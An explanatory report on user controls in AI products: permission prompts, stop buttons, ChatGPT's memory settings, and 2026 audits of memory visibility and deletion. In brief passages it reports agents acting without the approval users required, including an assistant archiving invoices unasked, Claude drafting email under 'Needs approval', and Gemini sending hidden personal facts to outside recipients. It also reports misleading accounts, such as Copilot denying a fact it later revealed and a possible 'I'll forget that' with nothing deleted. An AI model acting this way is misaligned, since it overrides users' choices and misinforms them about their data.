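# User-Facing Controls in AI Products: Memory Settings, Pause Buttons, Permission Prompts and Trust

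## Kinds of user control, and what it means to trust them

User-facing controls are the settings, buttons, prompts and records through which a person using an AI product can limit, direct or check it. Some control what the product remembers about the user, when it runs or what it may do, and others show what it has done. These controls matter more now that many AI products are agents, meaning systems that take actions, such as sending email or running commands, as well as answer questions. An agent's mistake can take effect without anyone acting on it.

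Managing email involves most of these controls. Suppose a caterer connects an AI assistant to her inbox. She leaves on the memory toggle, which determines whether the assistant may keep what it learns from her messages and use it in later chats. She then asks it to reply to the week's enquiries. The first reply triggers a permission prompt, a request for her to allow or refuse an action before the assistant takes it. She reads the draft and allows it, then allows four more with less care. The sixth quotes last year's prices. She allows that one too, notices the mistake, and presses the stop button too late. She later finds in the activity log, a record of what the assistant did, that it also archived a folder of unpaid invoices. She never asked for that, so it counts as overreach, an action that goes beyond the user's request.

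The caterer encountered four controls in one day, but none of them prevented a wrong price or a missing folder. Whether a control could have prevented either mistake depends largely on when it takes effect.

### Before, during and after the action

Interviews with programmers support dividing controls by when they are used. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use coding agents and found at least four kinds of oversight work: setting limits in advance, planning a task with the agent, watching it run, and reviewing the result. Earlier research had mostly described the last two. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, and nearly all used agents several times a week, so the findings may not apply to people who are not expert users, such as a caterer.

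Controls that act before the agent does include settings, quiet hours and standing rules. Quiet hours are set times when nobody can use a product, or when it may not contact the user. A standing rule is an advance instruction to allow, ask about or never permit a kind of action. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels for connected apps: "Always ask", reading without asking, taking low-risk actions without asking, and "Allow all actions". If the user hasn't chosen a setting, the default applies. These controls can block a whole class of actions at any hour, and the user only has to set them once. However, the user has to foresee which class of actions could cause problems. For example, a rule that lets the assistant send replies also lets it send replies with the wrong prices.

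An advance setting may also cover less than its name suggests. Changing an app's permission level in ChatGPT does not disconnect the app, and OpenAI keeps these permissions separate from Memory. If the caterer switched to "Always ask" but left the memory toggle on, eligible information from connected Google apps may still help personalize ChatGPT, according to OpenAI. Similarly, according to Google's instructions for an experimental agent, *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*, a user who has disconnected the Gmail app may still see the agent work in Gmail through its web browser if she asks it to.

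Users can intervene during a task through permission prompts, pause and stop buttons, and takeover, in which the user operates the agent's browser herself. Unlike a rule set in advance, a prompt shows the user the specific action, such as an email and its recipient, but it helps only if it appears and the user reads it. Stopping can prevent the next action but does not reverse the last one. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* offers "no guarantee" that the stop button in Work, the company's agent, will interrupt a running action. Mistral advises users to treat an action as done once it has reached the outside system.

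Stop buttons can also differ in scope. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, the Stop button in the Chrome side panel ends only the agent's web browsing. Gemini then tries to continue another way, perhaps with a different tool or a browser on a remote computer, though it may abandon the task. To cancel the whole task, the user must press the separate Stop button in Spark's text box. Tasks that start automatically need a further step. Some ChatGPT users can set a task to run whenever a matching message arrives in Gmail, and OpenAI tells them to pause or delete the task if they don't want it to run on new messages.

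Logs, deletion and undo cannot prevent the first mistake, but they can reveal it, sometimes repair it, and give the user a reason to change a rule before the next one. Mistral's Work shows every call to an outside tool in the chat, with the inputs, the outputs and whether the call succeeded. Repair is often manual. Google tells users who want to undo what Spark has done in Gmail or Google Docs to follow a link in Spark's confirmation and make the changes themselves. The caterer can restore her archived folder that way, but she cannot recall the email.

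People seem to notice this difference. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. On five-point scales, the students' average trust in the agent was lowest for writing and sending an email to a professor (3.10), and their desire for it to ask first was highest (4.65). For checking which file to submit for a grade, which the researchers had classed as the highest-stakes task, trust averaged 3.80 and the desire to be asked 2.40. In that task, students could verify the answer before handing anything in. All 20 objected that the email had gone out without a preview or confirmation, including one who had told the agent to send it. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the email differed from the file check in several ways at once, so the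 study cannot isolate irreversibility as the cause. Whatever the cause, when an action can't be undone, users can rely only on the controls available before or during it.

### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

A user who depends on a control has to decide how far to trust it. Much of the vocabulary for this comes from older research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar automation, which Lee and See (2004) reviewed in *Trust in automation*. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something acting for a person will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose by it. Reliance is the behavior that may follow, but one can occur without the other. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on.

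Trustworthiness, by contrast, is a property of the system. Lee and See equate it with what the automation can do, and *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI between a person's disposition to rely on a system and the properties that justify relying on it. Calibrated trust matches those properties. Overtrust exceeds them, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust falls short of them, as in some paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

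Users of an AI product have to calibrate their trust in its controls as well as in the agent, because a control can be as unreliable as the agent it restrains. A user might reasonably trust the assistant's prose and doubt its stop button. Lee and See use the term "functional specificity" for trust that follows the capabilities of each part of a system separately. Operators showed this in experiments, where a fault in one automatic controller did not lower their trust in similar controllers that worked independently.

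Whether ordinary users can calibrate their trust depends on what the product shows them. People often base trust on surface features that have no obvious link to capability. In one study that Lee and See cite, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and an informal one made it seem less so. A tidy privacy page could plausibly have the same effect. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) defines trust as calibrated when the system's trustworthiness causes it. By this definition, someone who trusts a delete button because the page around it looks professional does not have calibrated trust, even if the button works, because she would trust a broken one just as readily. Lee and See advised designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust", which is difficult advice for a company that wants people to connect their inboxes.

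### Perceived and effective control

Perceived control is how much control a user believes she has. Researchers usually measure it by asking her for a rating. Effective control is how much her choice changes what the system stores or does. A rating cannot establish that, so someone has to change the setting and check the system's behavior.

Users' general satisfaction with a chatbot is a poor guide even to how much control they feel they have. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) reports a survey in which 153 chatbot users rated their satisfaction at 4.22 on average and their control at 3.33, with only a moderate correlation between the two (r = 0.32).

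In the early summer of 2026, Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered an example of perceived control without effective control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested whether five commercial agents followed the permission settings the researchers selected. Claude let users set each permission to "Always allow", "Blocked" or "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, it sometimes went ahead without asking. For instance, it created an email draft after what the researchers took to be an automated review, in which a model rather than the user decides whether an action may proceed. An unsent draft does little harm, and the behavior may not have lasted, since commercial agents change quickly. But a user who had chosen that setting had good reason to expect that she would decide. Controls that do nothing can have a similar effect on users' feelings. *The Illusion of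 Control* found that viewers were more satisfied with a social media feed when it came with controls, whether or not they worked, although *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025) later found a much smaller effect.

In the opposite case, a user has effective control that she does not perceive. This attracts less notice because people rarely complain about a protection they have forgotten. OpenAI lets users set an account-wide permission level before they connect a particular app. Suppose a user picks "Always ask", forgets about it, and connects her calendar months later. She worries that ChatGPT can now move her appointments without asking. If the setting works as OpenAI describes and nothing overrides it, ChatGPT will ask her first. Because she doesn't remember the setting, she may waste time watching over the calendar or disconnect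 it unnecessarily.

### What a permission prompt protects

For permission prompts, effective control can be broken into parts. A prompt prevents a harmful action only if it appears, the user refuses, and the refusal holds. Over many harmful actions, then:

protection = (share of harmful actions that trigger a prompt) × (share of those that the user refuses) × (share of refusals that the system enforces)

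In an invented example, an agent attempts 1,000 harmful actions over a year across all its users. Prompts appear for 80% of them, or 800. Users refuse 60% of those, or 480. The system enforces 95% of the refusals, so it blocks 456 actions, and the protection is 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.456, or about 46%. Of the 544 harmful actions that go ahead, 200 never trigger a prompt, users allow 320, and 24 go through despite a refusal.

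No share can be larger than 1, so the product of the shares can't be larger than the smallest one. Here the smallest is the 60% refusal rate, so perfect prompting and enforcement would raise protection only to 60%. If hurried users refused only one harmful action in ten, protection would be at most 10%, however good the engineering was.

The factors also affect one another. Suppose the company now shows a prompt for every action, harmful or not, and users pay less attention as a result, an effect known as approval fatigue. The first share rises to 100%, but the refusal rate falls to, say, 40%. Protection drops to 1.00 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 38%, which is worse than before. The formula counts a misdirected invitation and a wiped archive equally unless one weights the actions by the damage they do, and it leaves out the time users spend approving harmless actions.

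Real products can fall short on any of the three factors. Prompts may be missing. Michael and Roesner found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, which could open Gmail freely. OpenAI has since replaced agent mode with another product, ChatGPT Work. Users may also fail to refuse when they should, because people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them, as Michael and Roesner note from earlier research. Finally, enforcement may be lacking. Their classification of agent permission systems includes a category with no known enforcement mechanism, in which permissions hold only if the agent complies with them.

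### Five questions to ask of any control

The same reasoning extends to toggles, stop buttons and logs, which can also fail at more than one point. Five questions locate the failure.

1. Can users find the control? In ChatGPT the way to an app's permissions leads through a menu called Plugins on some accounts and Apps on others, and the choices on offer vary with the account, the app and the workplace.
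2. Do they understand it? Someone who presses Stop in Chrome's side panel may reasonably believe that she has ended Spark's whole task.
3. Do they use it when it matters? If one of Spark's schedules runs while the user is offline, Google warns, she may not be able to stop an unintended action. The caterer was at her desk, and approved the wrong prices anyway.
4. Does it take effect? The wording of a setting cannot answer this. It takes a test, like the one that showed Claude creating a draft under "Needs approval".
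5. Can users check that it did? Michael and Roesner found a tag on Claude's action, marking it as needing no approval, in the browser's developer console, where few people ever look. A control may work perfectly well without leaving any visible trace, but then its users have only the company's word for it, and they would trust a broken one just as much.

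## ChatGPT's memory settings

ChatGPT can carry information about a user from one conversation into later ones, and OpenAI provides more than half a dozen controls over what it carries. Some delete information, while others keep it but stop ChatGPT from using it or bringing it up. The labels often don't make clear which is which, partly because OpenAI has rebuilt the memory system twice since 2024 and kept many of the older controls.

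### From a list to a summary

OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), users could ask ChatGPT to remember something or let it pick up details by itself. ChatGPT stored each detail as a separate saved memory and consulted it in later chats. A day after the announcement, the software developer Willison (2024) explained that OpenAI had given the model a tool called "bio", and that any text the model sent to this tool was added to its input at the start of future conversations. Users could read their saved memories in settings and delete them one at a time. From September 2024, ChatGPT also notified users when it changed their saved memories.

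This design made it easy for users to check what ChatGPT carried between chats, because everything was on the list except the custom instructions they had written themselves. Keeping the list accurate was harder. ChatGPT wrote notes only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July", so that note would still be on the list in August. Notes could also contradict one another. The technology site Thurrott quotes OpenAI's example of a user with one memory about training for a marathon and another about a sprained ankle.

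In April 2025, OpenAI added chat-history memory, which draws on past conversations without listing each remembered fact in settings. It had its own toggle, so users could keep their saved memories while turning off chat-history memory. Users who had already opted out of memory were opted out of the new feature by default. For everyone else who received it, the list in settings now covered only part of what ChatGPT could recall.

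Chat-history memory relied on a background process that OpenAI calls dreaming, which draws on many conversations and writes up what may be useful about the user without being asked. A more capable version began to reach users on June 4, 2026, and replaced the list as the main memory system. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's announcement of that version, explains that ChatGPT can now revise "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Users can read and edit a memory summary, a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel.

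Recall improved with each version. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports OpenAI's own scores for retrieving facts about the user: 41.5% for the saved memories of 2024, 67.9% for the 2025 combination of saved memories and early dreaming, and 82.8% for the 2026 system. In one example, a user asks what she needs to buy for "my photography setup", and ChatGPT has to recall which camera she owns. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and the score for keeping up with the passage of time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%.

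All of these scores measure how well ChatGPT uses what it knows, and none measures whether it forgets a fact on request. The preference score comes closest, because OpenAI counts "don't bring up Stan again" as a preference. If ChatGPT follows such requests no more often than it follows preferences in general, it fails to follow more than a quarter of them.

Since the move to a summary, users can no longer see a complete record of what ChatGPT remembers. OpenAI calls the summary a "high-level view" and warns that it may omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for the summary, or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. A fact missing from the summary may therefore still be in ChatGPT's memory. OpenAI does not define "unsuitable", but if the word covers sensitive subjects such as illness, the summary may leave out what a user most wants to check. Users also have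 less chance to object when memory changes, because dreaming updates it in the background instead of visibly during a chat.

However, the list was already incomplete by 2025, and chat-history memory had no page of its own. The summary shows at least the main points of what ChatGPT has gathered from past chats. Users can correct it in their own words and no longer have to remove every expired travel plan by hand. This is probably better for most everyday purposes, but it is worse for someone who wants to audit what ChatGPT has stored. Where OpenAI offers the option, users can go back to the old list in settings, but the list will again be incomplete if Reference chat history is on.

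### What each control does

The memory controls are in Settings, under Personalization and then Memory. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, they vary by plan, region, platform and workspace. Employers can manage some of them, as can the parents of a teenager with a linked account. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe a Privacy Center, introduced in September 2026, that gathers information about memory and other privacy matters, with links to the settings.

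Turning Memory off stops ChatGPT from personalizing its answers with remembered information but does not delete past chats. If the user turns Memory on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from any chats still in her history, presumably including those she had while it was off. "Delete and turn off memory", which OpenAI added in June 2026, also deletes the remembered information shown in the summary, but not past chats. Because the summary can omit details, it is unclear from this description whether the option also deletes details that ChatGPT remembers but does not show.

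Some accounts have separate toggles for the two older kinds of memory, and nothing about them indicates that turning one off deletes the information it controls while turning off the other keeps it. If a user turns off Reference chat history, OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days, but keeps the chats themselves and the saved memories. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* explains that turning off Reference saved memories stops ChatGPT from using saved memories but doesn't delete them. The user has to delete them separately. Turning off saved memories also turns off chat history, but turning off chat history leaves saved memories on.

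Users can correct the summary by typing in the text field below it or by highlighting a passage and writing a correction. Highlighting may also bring up the option "Don't mention this again". OpenAI says this option "reduces future references" to the information but doesn't promise to prevent them. Neither correcting the summary nor choosing this option changes the chat, file or email that the information came from.

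The Sources panel may appear below a response that draws on personal context. It can list a past chat, saved memory, custom instruction, file or connected email that contributed to the answer. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (2026) explains that the summary complements this older feature by giving an overview, while Sources shows what ChatGPT used for a particular answer. A user may be able to delete the saved memory or chat from the panel, or mark a source as not relevant. But the panel appears only after ChatGPT has used the information, and OpenAI acknowledges that it may not show every factor behind a response.

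Two other controls keep information separate from the start. One is project-only memory, which applies to projects, or folders of related chats and files. Chats in a project with this setting can draw on one another but not on anything outside the project, and outside chats cannot draw on the project. Willison (2025) had asked for something like this before it launched in August 2025, because he wanted some control over which older conversations ChatGPT considered. The setting does not delete any information. Since August 2026, users have been able to change it for existing unshared projects, though the change may take a few hours. Shared projects always use project-only memory.

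The other is temporary chat, which creates no memories and doesn't appear in the user's visible history. Until August 2026, it did not use existing memories either. Users can now choose between two versions before sending the first message, but they can't switch afterward. The default, unpersonalized version ignores memory, custom instructions and plugins (the add-ons that link ChatGPT to other apps). The personalized version can use all three. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the company may keep a copy of either kind for up to 30 days for safety. If the user saves a temporary chat of either kind, it becomes a regular chat, which ChatGPT may use to personalize later answers.

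Locking a chat, a feature OpenAI introduced in October 2026, hides it from the regular history and from search until the user enters a PIN or unlocks it with her device. Locking has a limited effect on memory, though it is easy to mistake for a memory control. New messages in a locked chat don't personalize regular chats, but ChatGPT keeps whatever it remembered from the conversation before she locked it. If she later unlocks it permanently, the whole conversation may become available to memory.

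### What continues with memory off

None of these settings disables what OpenAI calls limited safety and security uses of context. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one such use, the safety summary. A model trained for safety tasks writes this short factual note about earlier conversations, which may record signs that a user has considered suicide. ChatGPT uses the note only when it bears on a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps it for a limited but unspecified time. The summaries currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. Even an unpersonalized temporary chat may draw on such safety context.

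It makes sense to keep safety summaries outside the user's control, because a person in crisis or someone planning violence could otherwise turn them off and remove the warning signs. A request that looks harmless in one chat may look dangerous in light of an earlier one. In OpenAI's tests across multiple conversations, its updates improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

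The notes can also be wrong. Over more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance but 4.34 for factuality, and OpenAI's announcement mentions no page where users could read or correct them. When memory is off, ChatGPT stops using the past to personalize answers, but information can still pass between conversations. Users would have little reason to expect this from the setting's label.

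### Removing a diagnosis

Removing a single fact can take several steps because ChatGPT may have access to it in several places. Suppose the caterer told ChatGPT in March that she had celiac disease and asked it to remember this when suggesting recipes. She also uploaded a letter from her clinic, which ChatGPT stored in Library, where it keeps users' files. An email from the clinic is in her connected Gmail account, and her memory summary mentions the disease. She now plans menus with clients looking at her screen, so she wants ChatGPT to forget the diagnosis.

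OpenAI's instructions treat each copy separately:

| Action | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the saved memory | The note | The March chat, the clinic's letter and the email |
| Delete the March chat | That conversation | The saved memory, and any other chats that mention the diagnosis |
| Delete the item from the summary | The mention in the summary | The chat, file or email it came from |
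| Select "Don't mention this again" | Nothing | Every copy |
| Turn off Reference chat history | What ChatGPT remembered from past chats, within 30 days | The chats themselves and the saved memory |
| Delete the letter from Library | The file | Chats that discuss the letter |
| Disconnect Gmail | ChatGPT's future access to the account | The email in Gmail, and chats that already used it |

To remove every copy, she has to delete the saved memory, the item in the summary, the letter, and each chat that mentions the diagnosis, including archived ones. She also has to delete the clinic's email from Gmail or disconnect the account. Disconnecting it would also stop ChatGPT from accessing her catering customers' enquiries.

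Deleting the source chats before the item in the summary makes sense because ChatGPT keeps updating its memory from past chats, so the item might return if the chat it came from remains. OpenAI warns of something similar when a user turns Memory off and on again. Changes also take time to spread through the system, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days for safety and debugging.

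The caterer can check for remaining copies by asking ChatGPT what it remembers about her health, or by requesting a recipe and opening Sources. If the March chat appears there, she has missed a copy. Finding nothing is weaker evidence that she deleted them all, because neither the summary nor Sources is complete. Only a test of the system can show whether the controls work as OpenAI describes.

She would have more to remove if she had also connected her medical records. In 2024, OpenAI said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering health details unless the user explicitly asked. Under OpenAI's *Health privacy policy*, ChatGPT can now create memories from conversations that use connected health accounts if the user has memory on. Those memories may remain after the user disconnects the records.

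OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* describes a default under which ChatGPT asks before using connected health records to personalize a response. Since September 14, 2026, new health connections have instead followed the user's general setting for plugins. For users who have never changed that setting, ChatGPT can use the records when relevant without asking each time, although it still asks before sensitive actions such as emailing a training plan based on them. OpenAI justified the change by noting that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen to skip the prompts. However, the new default also applies to people who would prefer to be asked but never open the settings.

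OpenAI turns the new memory system off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for organizations that handle health information, but not for consumers, who may also enter their own diagnoses. If an administrator makes the feature available, OpenAI tells staff not to enter protected health information while using it, because the company's contract for such data does not cover the feature.

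An unpersonalized temporary chat would have spared the caterer most of this work. ChatGPT would not have created a memory of the diagnosis or kept the conversation in her history, though OpenAI might still have held a copy for up to 30 days. But she would have had to choose this mode before her first message and mention the disease again each time she wanted a suitable recipe.

### Asking ChatGPT to forget

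Many users would skip the menus and type "forget that I have celiac disease". OpenAI has encouraged people to control memory through the chat in this way since 2024. They can tell ChatGPT to remember something, forget it or not bring it up. They don't have to find the right setting, which is useful when the menus differ between accounts.

A spoken or typed request has a less definite effect than a button. If ChatGPT replies "I'll forget that", it may have deleted the saved memory, only noted that it should avoid the subject, or done nothing except write the reply. In the 2024 design, the model saved a note by sending text to the bio tool, a separate step from writing the reply that the user saw. If forgetting also depends on a separate step, ChatGPT could say it will forget something and fail to delete it. The request also creates another copy of the information. If the caterer asks ChatGPT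 to forget her celiac disease, that chat mentions the disease too, so she would also need to delete the chat.

Even an honest promise to forget a fact could mean either suppressing it or deleting it. Suppression keeps the fact in storage but changes whether ChatGPT brings it up, while deletion removes it from storage. Users usually can't tell which has happened, because ChatGPT stops mentioning the subject either way. They may find out only if suppression fails and ChatGPT mentions it again.

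Whether a user needs suppression or deletion depends on why she is asking. Someone who doesn't want to hear about a former partner named Stan may be better off with suppression, because ChatGPT has to keep some record that he is an unwelcome subject in order to avoid mentioning him. Deleting every trace of him would delete that record too, so ChatGPT could mention him if his name turned up in a new email.

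Telling ChatGPT not to mention a fact is a poor substitute for deleting it when the user is worried about who could find it or what else might happen to it. Anyone who opened the caterer's account could still read the March chat. On personal accounts, OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information to improve its models if "Improve the model for everyone" is on, and asking ChatGPT not to mention something does not change that setting.

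ChatGPT may keep using a fact even if it no longer mentions it. It could avoid the word "celiac" but still suggest one gluten-free dish after another, and a client might guess why. Memory can also influence ChatGPT's web searches, and OpenAI gives dietary preferences as an example of a detail that might shape a search.

A more useful reply to the caterer than "I'll forget that" would be "I've deleted the saved memory, but your March chat and the clinic's letter still mention the diagnosis", provided that ChatGPT had checked both points. She would then know which copies she still had to remove. If she believed "I'll forget that", she would have no reason to look for them.

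## Tests of what memory settings show and delete

OpenAI's instructions describe what each memory control in ChatGPT should do. In 2026, two research teams published tests of what such controls do in practice. One team studied the memories ChatGPT had saved about real people. The other invented users, gave their details to five AI products, deleted what the settings allowed, and checked how much the products could still recall.

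### What ChatGPT wrote about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly from Europe and the United States. The participants had obtained copies of their data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, and donated them. Each time ChatGPT saved a memory, its "bio" tool left a trace in these files. The researchers found 2,050 memories from 65 of the participants and matched each one to the message that triggered it.

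Users had explicitly requested only 84 of these memories, or 4%. ChatGPT created the other 96% unprompted. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget". This crude method would miss "keep in mind", and it may have missed requests in other languages, since the paper's examples are all English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mostly in another language. But even if users had made five times as many requests, ChatGPT would still have initiated about 80% of the memories.

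About 28% of the memories contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% contained the kinds of data the law protects most strictly, such as health and religion. These figures are rough because GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, did the labeling, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 memories. The 28% is probably too low legally, because the GDPR covers any information relating to an identifiable person, and a memory in someone's account usually relates to that person whatever it contains.

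ChatGPT's saved memories contained health information for 35% of participants, although OpenAI said it steered ChatGPT away from saving such details unless users asked. Users probably hadn't asked for most of these health memories, since requests to save memories were rare, but Dash and colleagues don't report how many followed a request.

The researchers also found psychological insights in 52% of the memories, though most were less intrusive than that term suggests. Of these memories, 73% recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals. A few were much more personal. One noted that a user felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another that a user relied on ChatGPT for advice because doctors were hard to reach and money was short.

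Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the memories were grounded in what users had said. The figure measures how many of the words in a memory also appeared in the user's history, not whether the memory was accurate. That history included earlier memories that ChatGPT had written, so an old mistake could make a new one look well grounded. The overlap with the triggering message alone was 47%. GPT-4o's ratings of whether each memory followed from the conversation are more informative. It rated 77% of memories as restatements or paraphrases, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. For instance, after one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved a note that the user likes Nirvana. Some ratings were too low because GPT-4o couldn't see files that users had uploaded.

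All 2,050 were listed memories. The study did not cover chat-history memory.

### Visible and recoverable memory

In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) looked for memories that users cannot see. They invented two people and gave each 83 personal facts, ranging from diet and job history to drug use and mental health. They chose unusual details that a product would be unlikely to produce by chance. In June and July 2026, they ran about 3,800 sessions on free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika.

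The researchers disclosed the facts in two ways. In ordinary chats, the invented user mentioned them while asking for help with a task and never asked the product to remember anything. In other sessions, the user pasted in a document or email that contained the facts and words such as "remember", and asked for a summary or a rewrite. These sessions imitated someone who wanted help with a text but did not intend to save its contents.

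To compare visible with recoverable memory, the researchers deleted the chats but left saved memory in place. They read the product's memory page, if it had one, and asked the general question "What do you remember about me?" They then asked about each fact separately. A fact counted as found if it turned up at least once. After ordinary chats, the results were:

| Product | Facts on the memory page | Facts found by specific questions | Gap in percentage points |
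|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 31.3 |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 30.1 |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 34.9 |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 0 |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | 9.6 |

ChatGPT's page showed 33 of the 83 facts, while specific questions recovered 59. The general question, which many users would probably try first, produced only 26. Claude did best on this measure, but its page showed only 21 of the 26 facts that the methods found in total. Specific questions also yielded 21, but not all the same ones.

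Pasted text widened the average gap from 21.2 to 25.5 points and made most products store more. Copilot stored 65.1% of the facts, up from 39.8%. Claude stored no identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, after ordinary chats, but stored half of them after the pasted text. A user who pastes a colleague's "remember to call me on this number" could create a memory without noticing.

Some gap was predictable for ChatGPT, because OpenAI acknowledges that chat-history memory doesn't appear as a list. The audit gives an idea of its size. It also shows why the caterer can't rely on asking ChatGPT whether it has forgotten her diagnosis. Copilot denied knowing one invented user's date of birth when the researchers asked directly, but revealed it in an adversarial test that used pressure, fictional scenarios or tasks that required the fact.

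Hidden memories can also reach people outside the account. In a separate trial, the researchers prompted Gemini to send emails, and 59 of the 83 facts reached an outside recipient at least once, although nobody had mentioned them in the conversation.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), an audit of health information in ChatGPT data, notes that audits like these may become harder now that a summary has replaced ChatGPT's list of memories. The researchers also found no memory field in the data they exported from Claude and Gemini, so they could not compare the three products.

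### What remains after deletion

To test deletion, Jarin and colleagues removed both the chats and the saved memories, waited 48 hours, and asked again. This time they measured the share of answers that revealed the correct fact. The average in the last column also includes the adversarial tests.

| Product | Direct questions, after ordinary chats | Direct questions, after pasted text | Average of all tests |
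|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 28.3% | 17.8% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 17.8% | 15.4% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 1.9% | 10.4% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 5.0% | 2.1% |

For ChatGPT, the average understates what an ordinary user would see, because direct questions recovered more than adversarial ones. After ordinary chats, ChatGPT answered 35.0% of direct questions correctly when the chats were deleted but the saved memories remained. Deleting the saved memories too lowered this only to 26.7%, while Claude's rate fell from 10.1% to 0.6%. The facts ChatGPT could still produce included a history of ulcerative colitis, an approved work visa and drug use.

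Some correct answers could have been lucky guesses. Nobody is likely to guess ulcerative colitis, but relationship status has only a few possible values, and ChatGPT still revealed it after the pasted-text sessions. The researchers labeled wrong guesses separately, but a right guess would count as a leak. The paper reports no control test on an account that had never received the facts, which would have shown how often this happens. The near-zero scores for Gemini and Claude after ordinary chats are a partial substitute, since they suggest that the direct questions didn't give the answers away. ChatGPT may guess more readily, though probably not often enough to account for more than a quarter of its answers.

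The model GPT-4.1 graded the answers and agreed with human labels on 99% of a sample of 500. An error rate of about 1% makes little difference to ChatGPT's result, but it is larger than some of Claude's results, so the researchers' conclusion that all five products leaked something after deletion is weakest for Claude.

Copilot's results show the danger of using only two invented people. In the accounts with ordinary chats, deleting saved memories barely changed its rate of correct answers to direct questions, from 24.8% to 23.8%. In the accounts with pasted text, the rate fell from 33.3% to 1.9%. The 10.4% average doesn't describe either case. Deletion seems to have failed in one case and worked in the other, and with so few accounts, a single failed deletion could explain most of the difference.

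The most serious doubt is whether Jarin and colleagues waited long enough. They waited two days, but OpenAI allows itself 30 after a user turns off Reference chat history, and they don't report turning that setting off. ChatGPT may have been drawing on chat-history memory that OpenAI had not yet removed. The Gemini results also suggest that time matters. Gemini's option to delete all memories was unavailable, so the researchers repeated the steps they had used to delete its chats. Correct answers to direct questions after ordinary chats still fell from 10.3% to zero.

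Repeating the test after 31 days, with Reference chat history off and a control account, would show whether deletion is slow or broken. The audit is good evidence that ChatGPT could recall supposedly deleted facts two days later, but weak evidence that it kept them permanently. Even a two-day delay can matter to someone who deletes a chat because a relative is about to borrow her laptop.

### A court order to keep deleted chats

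In 2025, OpenAI had to keep chats that ChatGPT users had deleted, even though the delete button worked as designed. The cause was a copyright lawsuit that the New York Times had brought against the company in late 2023. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. She wanted to establish whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

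The Decoder's *OpenAI starts retaining all ChatGPT user data* reports that the order covered users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team. It also covered businesses that used OpenAI's models through its API, unless OpenAI had agreed to retain none of their data. Willison's *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* points out that it covered even temporary chats. OpenAI called the order an "overreach" and asked the court to reconsider. The court refused, saying it was too early to judge whether the burden was proportionate, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*.

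On October 9, 2025, the court approved an agreement between the two sides that ended the order's general requirement to preserve new data as of September 26, a little over four months after the requirement began. Some exceptions remained, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, unless they came from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom, and continue preserving output from certain agreed accounts. In an October 22 update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the Times was still demanding a set of user data from April to September.

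The order could override the button because deletion has two stages. The user's click removes the chat from her history, and OpenAI normally erases its own copy within 30 days. Only the company can complete the second stage, and a court can forbid it to. Suppose that on June 1, 2025, the caterer had deleted a chat about her diagnosis. It would have vanished from her screen, but OpenAI would have had to keep a copy past July 1, the usual deadline for erasing it. If she lived in the United States, OpenAI would not have erased that copy when the order ended in September.

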